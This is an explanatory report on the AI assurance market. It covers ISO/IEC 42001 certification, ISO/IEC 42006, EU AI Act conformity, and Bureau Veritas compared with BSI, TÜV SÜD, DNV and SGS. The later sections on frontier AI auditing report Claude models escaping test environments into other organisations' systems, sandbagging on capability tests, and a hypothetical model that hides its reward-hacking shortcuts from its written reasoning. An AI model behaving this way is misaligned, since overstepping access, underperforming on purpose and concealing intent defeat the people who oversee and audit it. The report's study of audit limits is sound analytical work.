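# Bureau Veritas and rival certification firms in the AI assurance market

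## What does an AI certificate certify, and who checks the certifier?

Bureau Veritas is a French testing, inspection and certification (TIC) firm. TIC firms charge a fee to check products, sites or organisations against a written standard, then report or certify the result. The trade goes back to the nineteenth century. Bureau Veritas started in 1828 by informing marine insurers about the condition of ships, and the German TÜV companies descend from associations that inspected steam boilers. TIC customers now include toy makers, food processors, hospitals and data centres. In the past three years the large TIC firms have expanded into artificial intelligence, and Bureau Veritas competes for this work with BSI, TÜV SÜD, DNV, SGS and others. The work is part of AI assurance, which means evaluating AI systems, or the organisations behind them, and communicating the result to people who must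 decide whether to trust them.

The main certificate on sale is for conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, controls and reviews it uses to govern its AI. The certificate therefore applies to the organisation and is not a test result for a model or product.

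### From standard to accreditation

ISO and the IEC, which issued the standard, write standards through committees of national experts. Neither inspects companies or issues certificates, so the common phrase "ISO-certified" is misleading. Certification bodies, mostly commercial firms such as Bureau Veritas, do the auditing, and an accreditation body may or may not check them.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial for a given standard. UKAS grants it in the United Kingdom, ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and Accredia in Italy. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Germany's accreditation body, explains that each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses private certifiers and continues to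 monitor them. EU law ties each accreditation to a specific activity. Testing laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025, product certifiers ISO/IEC 17065, and management system certifiers ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42001 certification falls under ISO/IEC 17021-1, as does ISO 9001 certification for quality management.

Accreditation is generally voluntary for certificates of this kind, so a firm can audit a client against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate without any accreditation body having checked its work.

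### What the standard requires

Clauses 4 to 10 are mandatory and follow the cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting that ISO uses in all its management-system standards. The organisation identifies its context and sets the scope of the system (clause 4). Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (5), and it plans for risk (6). It provides competent people, resources and documentation (7), operates the processes it planned (8), monitors them through internal audits and management reviews (9), and corrects what goes wrong (10).

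Two assessments matter most. In the AI risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could go wrong with its AI, judges how likely and how serious that would be, and decides what to do about it. The AI system impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants might do little harm to its maker but a great deal to the applicants, and only the impact assessment is sure to identify the harm to them.

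Annex A then lists 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover data, the system life cycle, information for users and suppliers, among other things. The organisation need not adopt them all, but it records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it applies and justifies those it leaves out. The standard also sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies with very different appetites for risk can both conform. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that the definition of a high or unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law.

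### How an audit runs

The company applying for a certificate proposes its scope, meaning the activities and AI systems it will cover. The certification body uses the scope to pick auditors and set the number of audit days. It must also ask whether the company intends to withhold anything as confidential, including source code or raw data. If the auditors could not do an adequate audit without that material, the audit must wait until the company grants access. The certification body makes that judgement itself, and an audit can go ahead without any auditor seeing the source code.

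In stage 1 the auditors mostly review documents, including the policy, the risk and impact assessments, the Statement of Applicability and the internal audit reports, to decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they check what the organisation does in practice by interviewing staff and sampling records. For one system, they might look for its impact assessment, the approval before release, the logs, and the handling of a complaint. They work from samples throughout and have no general duty to test the AI system itself.

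Auditors record a nonconformity when the organisation fails to meet a requirement. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, as when the company has never carried out an impact assessment. A minor one is a lapse such as a review held two months late. Under the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body must verify that the client has fixed any major nonconformity before it certifies, but for a minor one it need only accept the client's plan to fix it. A company can therefore receive a certificate with known minor defects, and outsiders seldom learn of them because the audit report normally stays with the client.

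Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year and a recertification audit at the end. During that time, the certification body can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or narrow its scope.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the certifier

For its first nineteen months, ISO/IEC 42001 had no companion standard for auditors, and accreditation bodies that approved certifiers in that period relied on more general requirements. ISO/IEC (2025) filled this gap in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI (2025) presented the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, noting that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them also developed AI. BSI, Britain's national standards body,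 has a reasonable concern about independence, even though it also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and gains from any rule that sets accredited certifiers apart from cheaper rivals.

The competence rules require each auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems. One year of AI experience is a low minimum. Auditors must also have completed ten audit days or three full management-system audits in the past five years. The team must collectively know every Annex A control and understand the technical field in scope, such as language processing or image recognition. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, a team leader can count audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, in place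 of ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

The ISO/IEC text is stricter on impartiality. A certification body may not advise its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under the name of "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses if the material is generic, and it may point out room for improvement during an audit if it doesn't recommend a specific solution. It may not outsource the certification work, and it must carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

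A binding annex covers audit time, and a second annex gives worked calculations. Auditor days are the main cost of a certificate, so a certifier free to choose how many to use could win business by quoting fewer. ISO/IEC also bars certifiers from using preliminary visits to justify a shorter audit.

These rules bind a certifier only if an accreditation body enforces them. A firm without accreditation can claim to follow ISO/IEC 42006, but the buyer has only the firm's word for it.

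### A chatbot, a hiring tool and one certificate

Suppose a software company sells an AI chatbot that answers shoppers' questions for online stores and an AI tool that ranks job applicants. It seeks certification for "the development and provision of the customer-support chatbot" and leaves the hiring tool out of scope. In its Statement of Applicability, it excludes the controls on acquiring and preparing training data because it rents its language model from a supplier. It also excludes the control on giving outsiders a way to report harm because the stores handle complaints. The auditors find one minor nonconformity and accept the company's plan to fix it. The certification body issues the certificate, and the company puts "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its home page.

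A store considering the chatbot can infer from the certificate that, at the time of the audit, outsiders found that the company had assigned responsibility for the chatbot, assessed its risks and impacts, and set up a routine for reviewing and correcting its own work. The store cannot infer that the chatbot answers correctly, resists manipulation, or treats customers fairly, because the auditors may never have asked it a question. It also cannot assume that anyone has examined the training data.

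A recruitment agency interested in the hiring tool can infer much less. The same managers may run both products, so their good habits may have carried over to the hiring tool. But nobody checked, and the agency would not guess that from the home page. The company also may not use the certificate to label the product, because every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued under ISO/IEC 42006 must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

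How would a buyer find out? Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) recommends asking for three items together:

- the certificate number;
- the name of the certification body, the body that accredited it, and the date of its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular;
- the Statement of Applicability, or at least the list of excluded controls.

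The agency can use the certificate number to look for the certificate in IAF CertSearch, an international database that does not let users browse a certifier's certificates. The certificate will show the scope, which omits the hiring tool. The agency also needs to compare the accreditation date with the date of issue. If the certifier issued the certificate in March 2025 and gained its accreditation that November, no accreditation body had yet approved its ISO/IEC 42001 work when it certified the company. Accreditation for ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 does not cover that work. The Statement of Applicability shows which controls were excluded, and the store might well object to the missing channel for reporting harm. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the Statement on which it rests, so the buyer can tell whether the supplier has sent the right one.

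Public records are a poor substitute for asking. Tesseract Academy searched more than 9,000 records in the UKAS register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI had announced a UKAS accreditation for it. Even reading a Statement of Applicability takes some effort, since the standard has to be bought. The US standards agency NIST publishes a free table linking its AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001, but none of the table's 281 links is to an Annex A control, and it refers to the final draft of the standard. Tesseract Academy sells checks of suppliers' AI claims, so it benefits when buyers believe such claims are hard to verify. Its counts are reproducible, though, and it published the code and data for the NIST comparison.

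### Why the certificate is not compliance with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for AI systems, and for the companies that provide or use them, according to each system's intended purpose. A mature management system therefore does not establish that a particular product is lawful. The invented company has certified its support chatbot, which would normally fall under light transparency duties, but not its tool for ranking job applicants, which belongs to the heavily regulated high-risk class. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the two European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, lists hiring among its key examples.

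Under the Act, the provider of the hiring tool does its own assessment, without an outside examiner. For high-risk uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, providers check their own quality management system and technical documentation, then declare conformity. Only some systems involve a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU state to carry out outside conformity checks. Providers of biometric systems need one unless they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case they may choose to assess themselves. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, goes through the procedure in that product's own legislation, and counts as high-risk by this route only if that legislation already requires a third-party assessment.

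Certifiers do not always describe this accurately. In their slides for a BSI webinar, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) told potential customers that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system would need third-party assessment. According to Jacobs and colleagues' account of Article 43, that is wrong for the hiring tool and for most uses on the Act's high-risk list.

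The same slides are more reliable on why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. Naderi and colleagues found nothing in the standard about a regulatory compliance strategy, reporting serious incidents to the authorities, or dealing with regulators and notified bodies. A company can also opt out of the standard's data controls by writing a justification, which it cannot do with a legal duty. The European standard EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC adopted in July 2026, follows Article 17 and applies to a defined set of AI systems, with evidence for each one. A company with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system would still have a head start, because the two standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning, documentation and review.

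EN 18286 has a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised this presumption prematurely, on 23 July. The citation appeared on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The presumption extends only to what the standard covers, and the companion standards on matters such as data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity were still in development that month. Because the presumption comes from applying the standard, the maker of the hiring tool can follow EN 18286 and assess itself without buying a certificate.

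The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because these standards were slow to arrive. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for hiring tools was 2 August 2026.

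## What does Bureau Veritas offer, and how does it compare with BSI, TÜV, DNV and SGS?

AI assurance is a small part of Bureau Veritas's very large inspection business. The company had revenue of EUR 6,466.4 million in 2025, according to Bureau Veritas' *Sector-leading organic revenue growth of 6.5% in FY 2025* (2026). It employs 82,000 people, works in 140 countries and has been in the CAC 40, the index of France's largest listed companies, since late 2024, according to an agency report in La Télé's *Bureau Veritas affiche une hausse de 10,1 % de ses ventes* (2026). Its Business Assurance division handles management-system certificates. That division grew by 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026, the slowest of the company's four divisions, while buildings and infrastructure grew by 13.7%.

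Bureau Veritas has two main AI products. It certifies organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, and since April 2026 it has sold an audit that includes direct tests of AI systems and ends in a report. It developed the audit with Amazon Web Services (AWS).

### Certificates for a police force and a telecoms operator

Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), an announcement of 13 July, presents the company as accredited by Accredia for the standard. It does not date the accreditation or mention ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers.

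The missing date matters because Bureau Veritas had already been certifying clients for more than a year. Bureau Veritas reported in *BV Dubai ISO Certification to Dubai Police* (21 May 2025) that it had awarded Dubai Police a certificate at the World Police Summit. It didn't name an accreditation body or give the scope, so the certificate could cover AI used to answer questions about traffic fines, match faces or decide where to send patrols. Bureau Veritas also praised the force's "commitment to implementing world-class AI governance practices". An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can't support the "world-class" part, because it only establishes whether an organisation conforms to the standard, which has no higher grades.

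Bureau Veritas' service page, *ISO 42001:2023*, also presents the Italian telecoms operator Fastweb as a client. Siili Solutions, a Finnish software company, is another.

On the same page, Bureau Veritas tells buyers that certification results in "fewer operational incidents, faster issue triage, and stronger regulatory defensibility". It gives no incident figures from before and after certification and no comparison with uncertified companies. It also lists "robust testing against misuse and adversarial inputs" among the safeguards that certification puts into operation. A client may well do such testing, but ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice of tests to the client. Bureau Veritas is more careful about the law in its July 2026 announcement, where it acknowledges that certification is not a legal requirement and describes it as support for preparing to meet the EU AI Act.

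### The audit built on Amazon's tool

Bureau Veritas (2026) launched the AWS-based audit on 1 April. After a pre-audit, the auditors review the client's documents, visit its premises and test its AI systems directly. They assess eight "pillars": security, robustness, data privacy, governance, fairness, explainability, controllability and transparency. The client receives a report on how developed its AI practices are, with recommendations for closing the gaps, but no certificate.

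The direct tests are the main advance on an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. In the earlier shopping chatbot example, an auditor with a testing tool could ask the chatbot hundreds of questions and count the wrong or harmful answers. How much this would show about the chatbot depends on which questions the auditor asks and what error rate counts as acceptable. Bureau Veritas disclosed neither in its launch announcement.

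The software is AWS AI Risk Intelligence (AIRI), from the AWS Generative AI Innovation Center, a team that helps companies design and deploy AI. AIRI automates the document review and the direct testing, which Bureau Veritas says cuts an audit from several weeks to a few days. The saving is plausible because software reads policies and runs test questions much faster than people do. But Bureau Veritas gave no comparison of the faults that the faster and slower audits find. ISO/IEC 42006 limits how far a certifier can cut audit time for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but not for maturity reports.

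AWS also influenced the criteria. Its own responsible AI framework has eight dimensions, which nearly match Bureau Veritas's eight pillars. Bureau Veritas has separate pillars for privacy and security, which AWS combines, and none for safety, which in AWS's list covers harmful output and misuse. AWS also sells the computing services and models that many clients' AI systems run on, so a buyer might want to know who can change the tests. Bureau Veritas says it adapted the tool to its own audit processes, and it calls the resulting report independent.

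Bureau Veritas aims the audit at large and mid-sized European companies, beginning in France, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries. It presents the audit as a way to "assess and demonstrate" compliance with the AI Act. The audit can help a company find gaps, but it has no special standing under the Act. Bureau Veritas launched it more than three months before CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the European standard for AI quality management, so the first version could not have used the final text. In the United Kingdom, where the Act does not apply, the audit relies on international standards, notably ISO's.

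To promote its services, Bureau Veritas cites an AWS survey in which 68% of companies had trouble interpreting the Act, and warns that non-compliance can cost up to 7% of annual revenue. The 7% maximum is for prohibited practices, such as social scoring. If a large company breaches the high-risk rules, which would cover a hiring tool, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

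### How much of the billion euros is AI assurance?

Bureau Veritas held a Capital Markets Day for investors on 22 September 2026. In the headline of its release, the company set a target of EUR 1 billion in revenue from "AI-driven markets and services" by 2030, equal to about 15% of its 2025 revenue. Readers could easily mistake this for a forecast of revenue from AI audits and certificates.

Most of Bureau Veritas's AI target is for work other than AI assurance. Quartr's *Bureau Veritas (BVI) investor relations material*, an automated summary of the company's documents, divides the target into EUR 800 million from AI-driven markets and EUR 200 million from AI-related services. The company's recent buying fits this split. In April 2026 it agreed to acquire Lotusworks, an Irish company that works on data centres and semiconductor plants. According to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Bureau Veritas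 to Acquire Lotusworks to Strengthen AI Infrastructure Capabilities* (2026), Lotusworks provides quality control, calibration, maintenance and commissioning, which means checking that a new building's equipment works before the owner starts to use it. The AI boom creates a lot of this work, but testing a data centre's equipment doesn't show how the AI models that run there behave.

La Télé described the target as a tripling of AI revenue, which implies a base of roughly EUR 330 million. Bureau Veritas described the Lotusworks deal as creating a growth platform of about EUR 300 million in data centres and semiconductors. If the company counts that platform in its base, little of its current AI revenue comes from anything else.

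The EUR 200 million for services covers cybersecurity, data integrity and automated monitoring as well as the assurance of AI systems, according to La Télé's report. Even the whole amount would equal only about 3% of the company's 2025 revenue, and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be a fraction of that. Under its investor targets, the company expects to earn much more from inspecting the buildings. HEC Stories' *Hinda Gharbi at HEC Morning Talks* nonetheless called the chief executive "The CEO Who Wants to Certify the AI World" when she spoke at the French business school HEC in June.

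### The rivals

All five firms in the table sell ISO/IEC 42001 certification. They audit against the same text, so the certificate alone gives a buyer little reason to prefer one firm over another. Their other AI work varies more.

| Firm | Ownership | Distinctive AI work | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau Veritas | Listed in Paris | Audit using an AWS tool | Governance and AI systems, with direct tests |
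| BSI | Royal Charter company without shareholders | Schemes of October 2026 | Includes the performance of language models |
| TÜV SÜD | Owned by an association and a foundation | Attestation service | The requirements named in each attestation |
| DNV | Owned by a Norwegian foundation | Recommended practice for AI-enabled systems | A system in its setting, claim by claim |
| SGS | Listed in Zurich | Certification against the standard's final draft | The management system |

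**BSI** has the widest set of accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, from RvA in the Netherlands, UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States. These let BSI offer a locally recognised certificate in several large markets, but they do not necessarily make its audits stricter.

In March 2026 BSI also gained an accreditation for high-risk biometrics, such as systems that identify people by their faces. This is one of the few areas of the AI Act where a certifier may have a legal role, although the option of self-assessment could keep the market small. The accreditation supports an application to become a notified body but does not make BSI one.

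The October 2026 schemes extend BSI's work from assessing management systems towards assessing products. They include language-model performance, which raises difficulties that a management-system audit avoids. The examiner must choose the tasks, set a pass mark and decide how long the result remains valid. If a company rents its model, the supplier may replace it a month after the test. A buyer would therefore need the model version and the test conditions as well as the result.

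**TÜV SÜD** is one of several competing TÜV companies, so "TÜV-certified" does not identify the certifier. TÜV SÜD offers attestation as well as certification. ISO defines an attestation as any statement, based on a decision, that something has fulfilled specified requirements, and a certification as an attestation issued by an independent third party. An attestation can therefore follow a demanding examination or a narrow one, and a buyer has to read the list of requirements and find out who chose them to tell which.

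TÜV SÜD also owns part of TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture with TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Nord, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen. The lab's job is to turn legal requirements for AI into criteria and methods that examiners can use. Its parent companies, not the lab, issue certificates. The lab's work could matter more than another certificate, because examiners cannot check AI Act requirements such as an "appropriate level of accuracy" until someone defines a test.

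**DNV**, which like Bureau Veritas began by classifying ships, has published a method for assessing the AI system itself. DNV-RP-0671, its 2023 recommended practice on AI-enabled systems, relies on an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for a particular use. The assessor describes the system and the people who depend on it, sets out the claims that need to be true, and gathers evidence for each claim.

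Suppose a shipowner wants a drone that finds cracks inside cargo tanks. One claim might be that the drone detects 95% of cracks longer than five centimetres in poor light. The evidence would come from flights through tanks where inspectors already know where every crack is. This approach links the conclusion to a task and a setting, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not do. It also takes more work for each system. A recommended practice is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

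**SGS** is a listed Swiss company whose testing and inspection business is similar in breadth to Bureau Veritas's. In AI certification, it is best known for starting early. **LRQA**, formerly part of the ship classification group Lloyd's Register, also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

### Which certificate came first?

In October 2023, two months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, SGS certified AI Clearing, which makes software for tracking construction work, against the standard's final draft. A final draft is usually very close to the published text, so the audit may have covered almost the same requirements.

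KPMG Australia, part of the international accounting and consulting network, became BSI's first ISO/IEC 42001 client in November 2024. SamCert, a client of DNV, claims to be the first in Europe. These claims can all be true, since AI Clearing's is based on a draft, KPMG Australia's covers only BSI's clients and SamCert's covers only Europe. They are hard to check because no public list shows every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in order of issue, and a certificate from an unaccredited firm may not appear in any shared database.

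A claim to be first is about speed, and the auditors who assessed the earliest clients had little or no practice with the standard. On the usual three-year cycle, a certificate issued in October 2023 expired in October 2026, and one issued in November 2024 will expire in November 2027. For a buyer today, a recent recertification would be better evidence than the original announcement.

### Nineteen months without rules for AI auditors

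KPMG Australia and Dubai Police were both certified in the nineteen months between the publication of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006. During that time, no AI-specific rule stopped a certifier from sending a team with a strong background in information security and very little in AI.

The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 still bound accredited certifiers, and an accreditation body could examine how a certifier applied them to AI. The information security standards were also published in this order, with ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005 and ISO/IEC 27006, its companion for certifiers, in 2007.

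The gap leaves buyers more dependent on the individual certifier, though it does not show that the early audits were poor or invalidate the certificates. One firm could have assigned experienced AI engineers and given them plenty of time, while another could have reused its information-security checklist, and both clients would have received an "ISO/IEC 42001" certificate. Accreditation reduced that difference but did not remove it, because the accreditation bodies also lacked common AI-specific criteria.

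In the Dubai Police case, it is unclear whether any accreditation body had approved Bureau Veritas's ISO/IEC 42001 work by May 2025. Bureau Veritas could settle this by publishing the accreditation date and the name of the group company that holds the accreditation.

The gap did not close for every client in July 2025. Certifiers needed time to change their procedures, so a certificate from that autumn may still follow the older rules. If it lacks the disclaimer about labelling that ISO/IEC 42006 requires, it probably predates the certifier's move to the new rules. Certificates issued during the nineteen-month gap last three years, so they will all expire by July 2028. Their holders will then need a recertification audit, which an accredited certifier should carry out under ISO/IEC 42006.

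## Can these audits say anything about the safety of advanced AI?

Several leading AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the certifiers they name are specialist compliance auditors rather than large TIC firms. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had been certified by Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor accredited by ANAB. Schellman also audited IBM (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). Microsoft used Mastermind, which is accredited by the International Accreditation Service (IAS).

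| Company | Certifier it names | Scope it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Schellman | "Our AI management system" |
| IBM | Schellman | Management system for the Granite language models |
| Microsoft | Mastermind | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models, and Security Copilot |
| AWS | None | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |

The AWS entry comes from Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, which dates the certificate to November 2024 and reports that the follow-up audit a year later had no findings. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, says Google Cloud also has a certificate, but it doesn't name the certifier and says only that the certificate covers parts of Google's AI operations.

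CEPA also lists OpenAI as a holder of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is probably a mistake. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists the audits that apply to each of its products. These include SOC 2, a common American report on security controls, and the ISO standards for information security and privacy, but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* did not list the standard in November 2026 either. A company with the certificate would have little reason to leave it off pages written for customers. The confusion may come from Microsoft's certificate, which includes the OpenAI models offered on Azure but concerns how Microsoft manages its own service.

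Most of these scopes are much narrower than the company's name suggests. Microsoft's covers a catalogue of models for customers and an assistant for security staff, so a buyer can't assume it extends to an experimental model in Microsoft's research labs. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list any models or products, though it directs readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center.

Schellman's audit of IBM took less than three months and found no nonconformities, meaning no failures to meet the standard in the work it sampled. The standard covers IBM's management of its Granite models rather than the models themselves, although an IBM vice-president called Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar".

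### Why an advanced developer might need a management audit

The best argument for certification is that many safety failures are partly failures of management. A company training a very capable model needs assigned responsibilities, risk records, a process for handling problems and an outside check at least as much as the maker of a shopping chatbot does.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents. After such an incident, someone needs the authority to stop the tests. Staff have to work out which systems the model reached, tell the owners, repair the test environment and check later that the repair worked. A management-system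 auditor can ask for evidence of each step, but a test of the model's abilities would reveal nothing about them.

Anthropic made these disclosures well after its certification in January 2025. That doesn't show that Schellman did a poor audit, since a company can meet the standard and still have incidents, and disclosure may be a sign that Anthropic's procedures worked.

Some researchers who want much deeper audits also support examining management. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that outside assessments of advanced AI concentrate on what models can do, with comparatively little on risk governance or safety culture. They want auditors to examine governance alongside the models and the computing hardware. An auditor who knows who wrote a safety document, and what pressures they faced, can better judge how far to trust it. Interviews might reveal,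 for instance, that managers press safety staff to approve releases early. Certification bodies already have experience in this kind of work.

### What the auditors leave untested

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor can also check that staff ran the test and that a manager approved the result. But the auditor has no duty to repeat the test, and may not notice if it was too easy or if the model performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Similarly, an audit can establish that the company looks for deception by the model and misuse by customers, but not how often they occur.

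Even a small model can have faults that don't appear in its paperwork. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt a model that reads emotions from faces, originally part of an interactive art installation, and assessed it against a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original data contained too little information about race and age for a proper fairness assessment, and tests also revealed inconsistent performance and weaknesses in the testing procedures. The researchers then improved the model until it met the criteria they had examined. This was a demonstration rather than an independent audit, because they assessed their own system and covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses and failures to check.

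### The Cruise crash as an audit case

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) applies the standard to a well-documented accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, but then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it.

The researchers divided the standard's mandatory clauses into 159 audit questions and tried to answer them from public records of the accident. They could answer only 51, finding 50 nonconformities and one conformity. This isn't a fair score for Cruise as a whole, because accident reports concentrate on failures and seldom describe work that went well. The researchers also used the same reports to gather evidence and to interpret the case, so the exercise doesn't independently validate their method.

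The locations of the problems are more informative than their number. The car lost track of the pedestrian's position and moved when it should have stayed still. Remote staff may not have had enough time and authority to intervene, and Cruise's communication after the accident was incomplete. Surve and colleagues classified both the communication failure and the unsafe manoeuvre as major nonconformities. An ordinary audit report could therefore give them equal weight, although the first requires better disclosure rules and the second requires engineers to test how the car behaves after a collision.

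Surve and colleagues propose to fix this by having an assessor record which part of the system each audit finding concerns and score how well the company monitors and improves the relevant practice. Software then applies fixed rules to recommend an action. The method can show engineers which part needs testing, but they still have to test it.

The researchers also tried the method on Meridian Robotics, an invented company that had good emergency stops but did not monitor how its AI performed in use. Meridian met 143 of the 159 requirements, or 89.9%. Only 49 of those 143 answers, or 34.3%, reached the researchers' "High" category for assurance. With other reasonable cut-offs, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. The researchers made up both the company and the categories, so the example shows that a company can conform and still have weak practices, but not how common this is.

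It is unclear whether an audit before the Cruise crash would have helped. An auditor could have asked whether Cruise had assessed the risks of pulling over after a collision. But no one would have discovered what the car would do with a person underneath unless they had thought of that situation and tested it.

### What a deeper audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They count a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. Their auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

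They want the audit to cover the whole company because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer might submit its best-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one internally. It might also relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the auditors leave. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a narrow scope can mislead people in the same way.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can give:

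| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, the ability to turn off some safeguards, selected documents | Differences between documents and practice, hidden training runs, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
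| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits by several audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors have to take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities but largely accept what the company tells them about training. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion would apply only to the system they tested and could soon go out of date. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the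 company is trying to cheat, as a government might fear when checking whether a rival country is complying with a treaty.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they called both dates uncertain. They roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels.

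Real examples are scarce. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues consider this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so this judgment is partly METR's view of its own work.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would probably fall below AAL-1, because AAL-1 requires auditors to test the model for dangerous abilities and a company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without any such test. This is a judgement based on the published criteria, not a rating by Brundage and colleagues. Time isn't the obstacle, since IBM's certification took about as long as an AAL-1 audit might. A good ISO/IEC 42001 audit could even go beyond AAL-1 in how it examines the organisation, because its auditors sample decision records and compare them with what staff say, which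 is closer to AAL-2.

Bureau Veritas's direct tests and BSI's new language-model scheme narrow this gap, but they are limited by what the client can give an auditor. An online store that rents a model, for example, doesn't have the model's training records or earlier versions. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

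### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

A hypothetical training error shows the difference between auditing a process and examining a model. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a developer penalises its model during training for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task properly. The developer accidentally applies the penalty to the written reasoning as well, which gives the model an incentive to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

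The model might then discuss fewer shortcuts while still taking many of them. This is plausible because OpenAI found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour and makes the model hide its intent.

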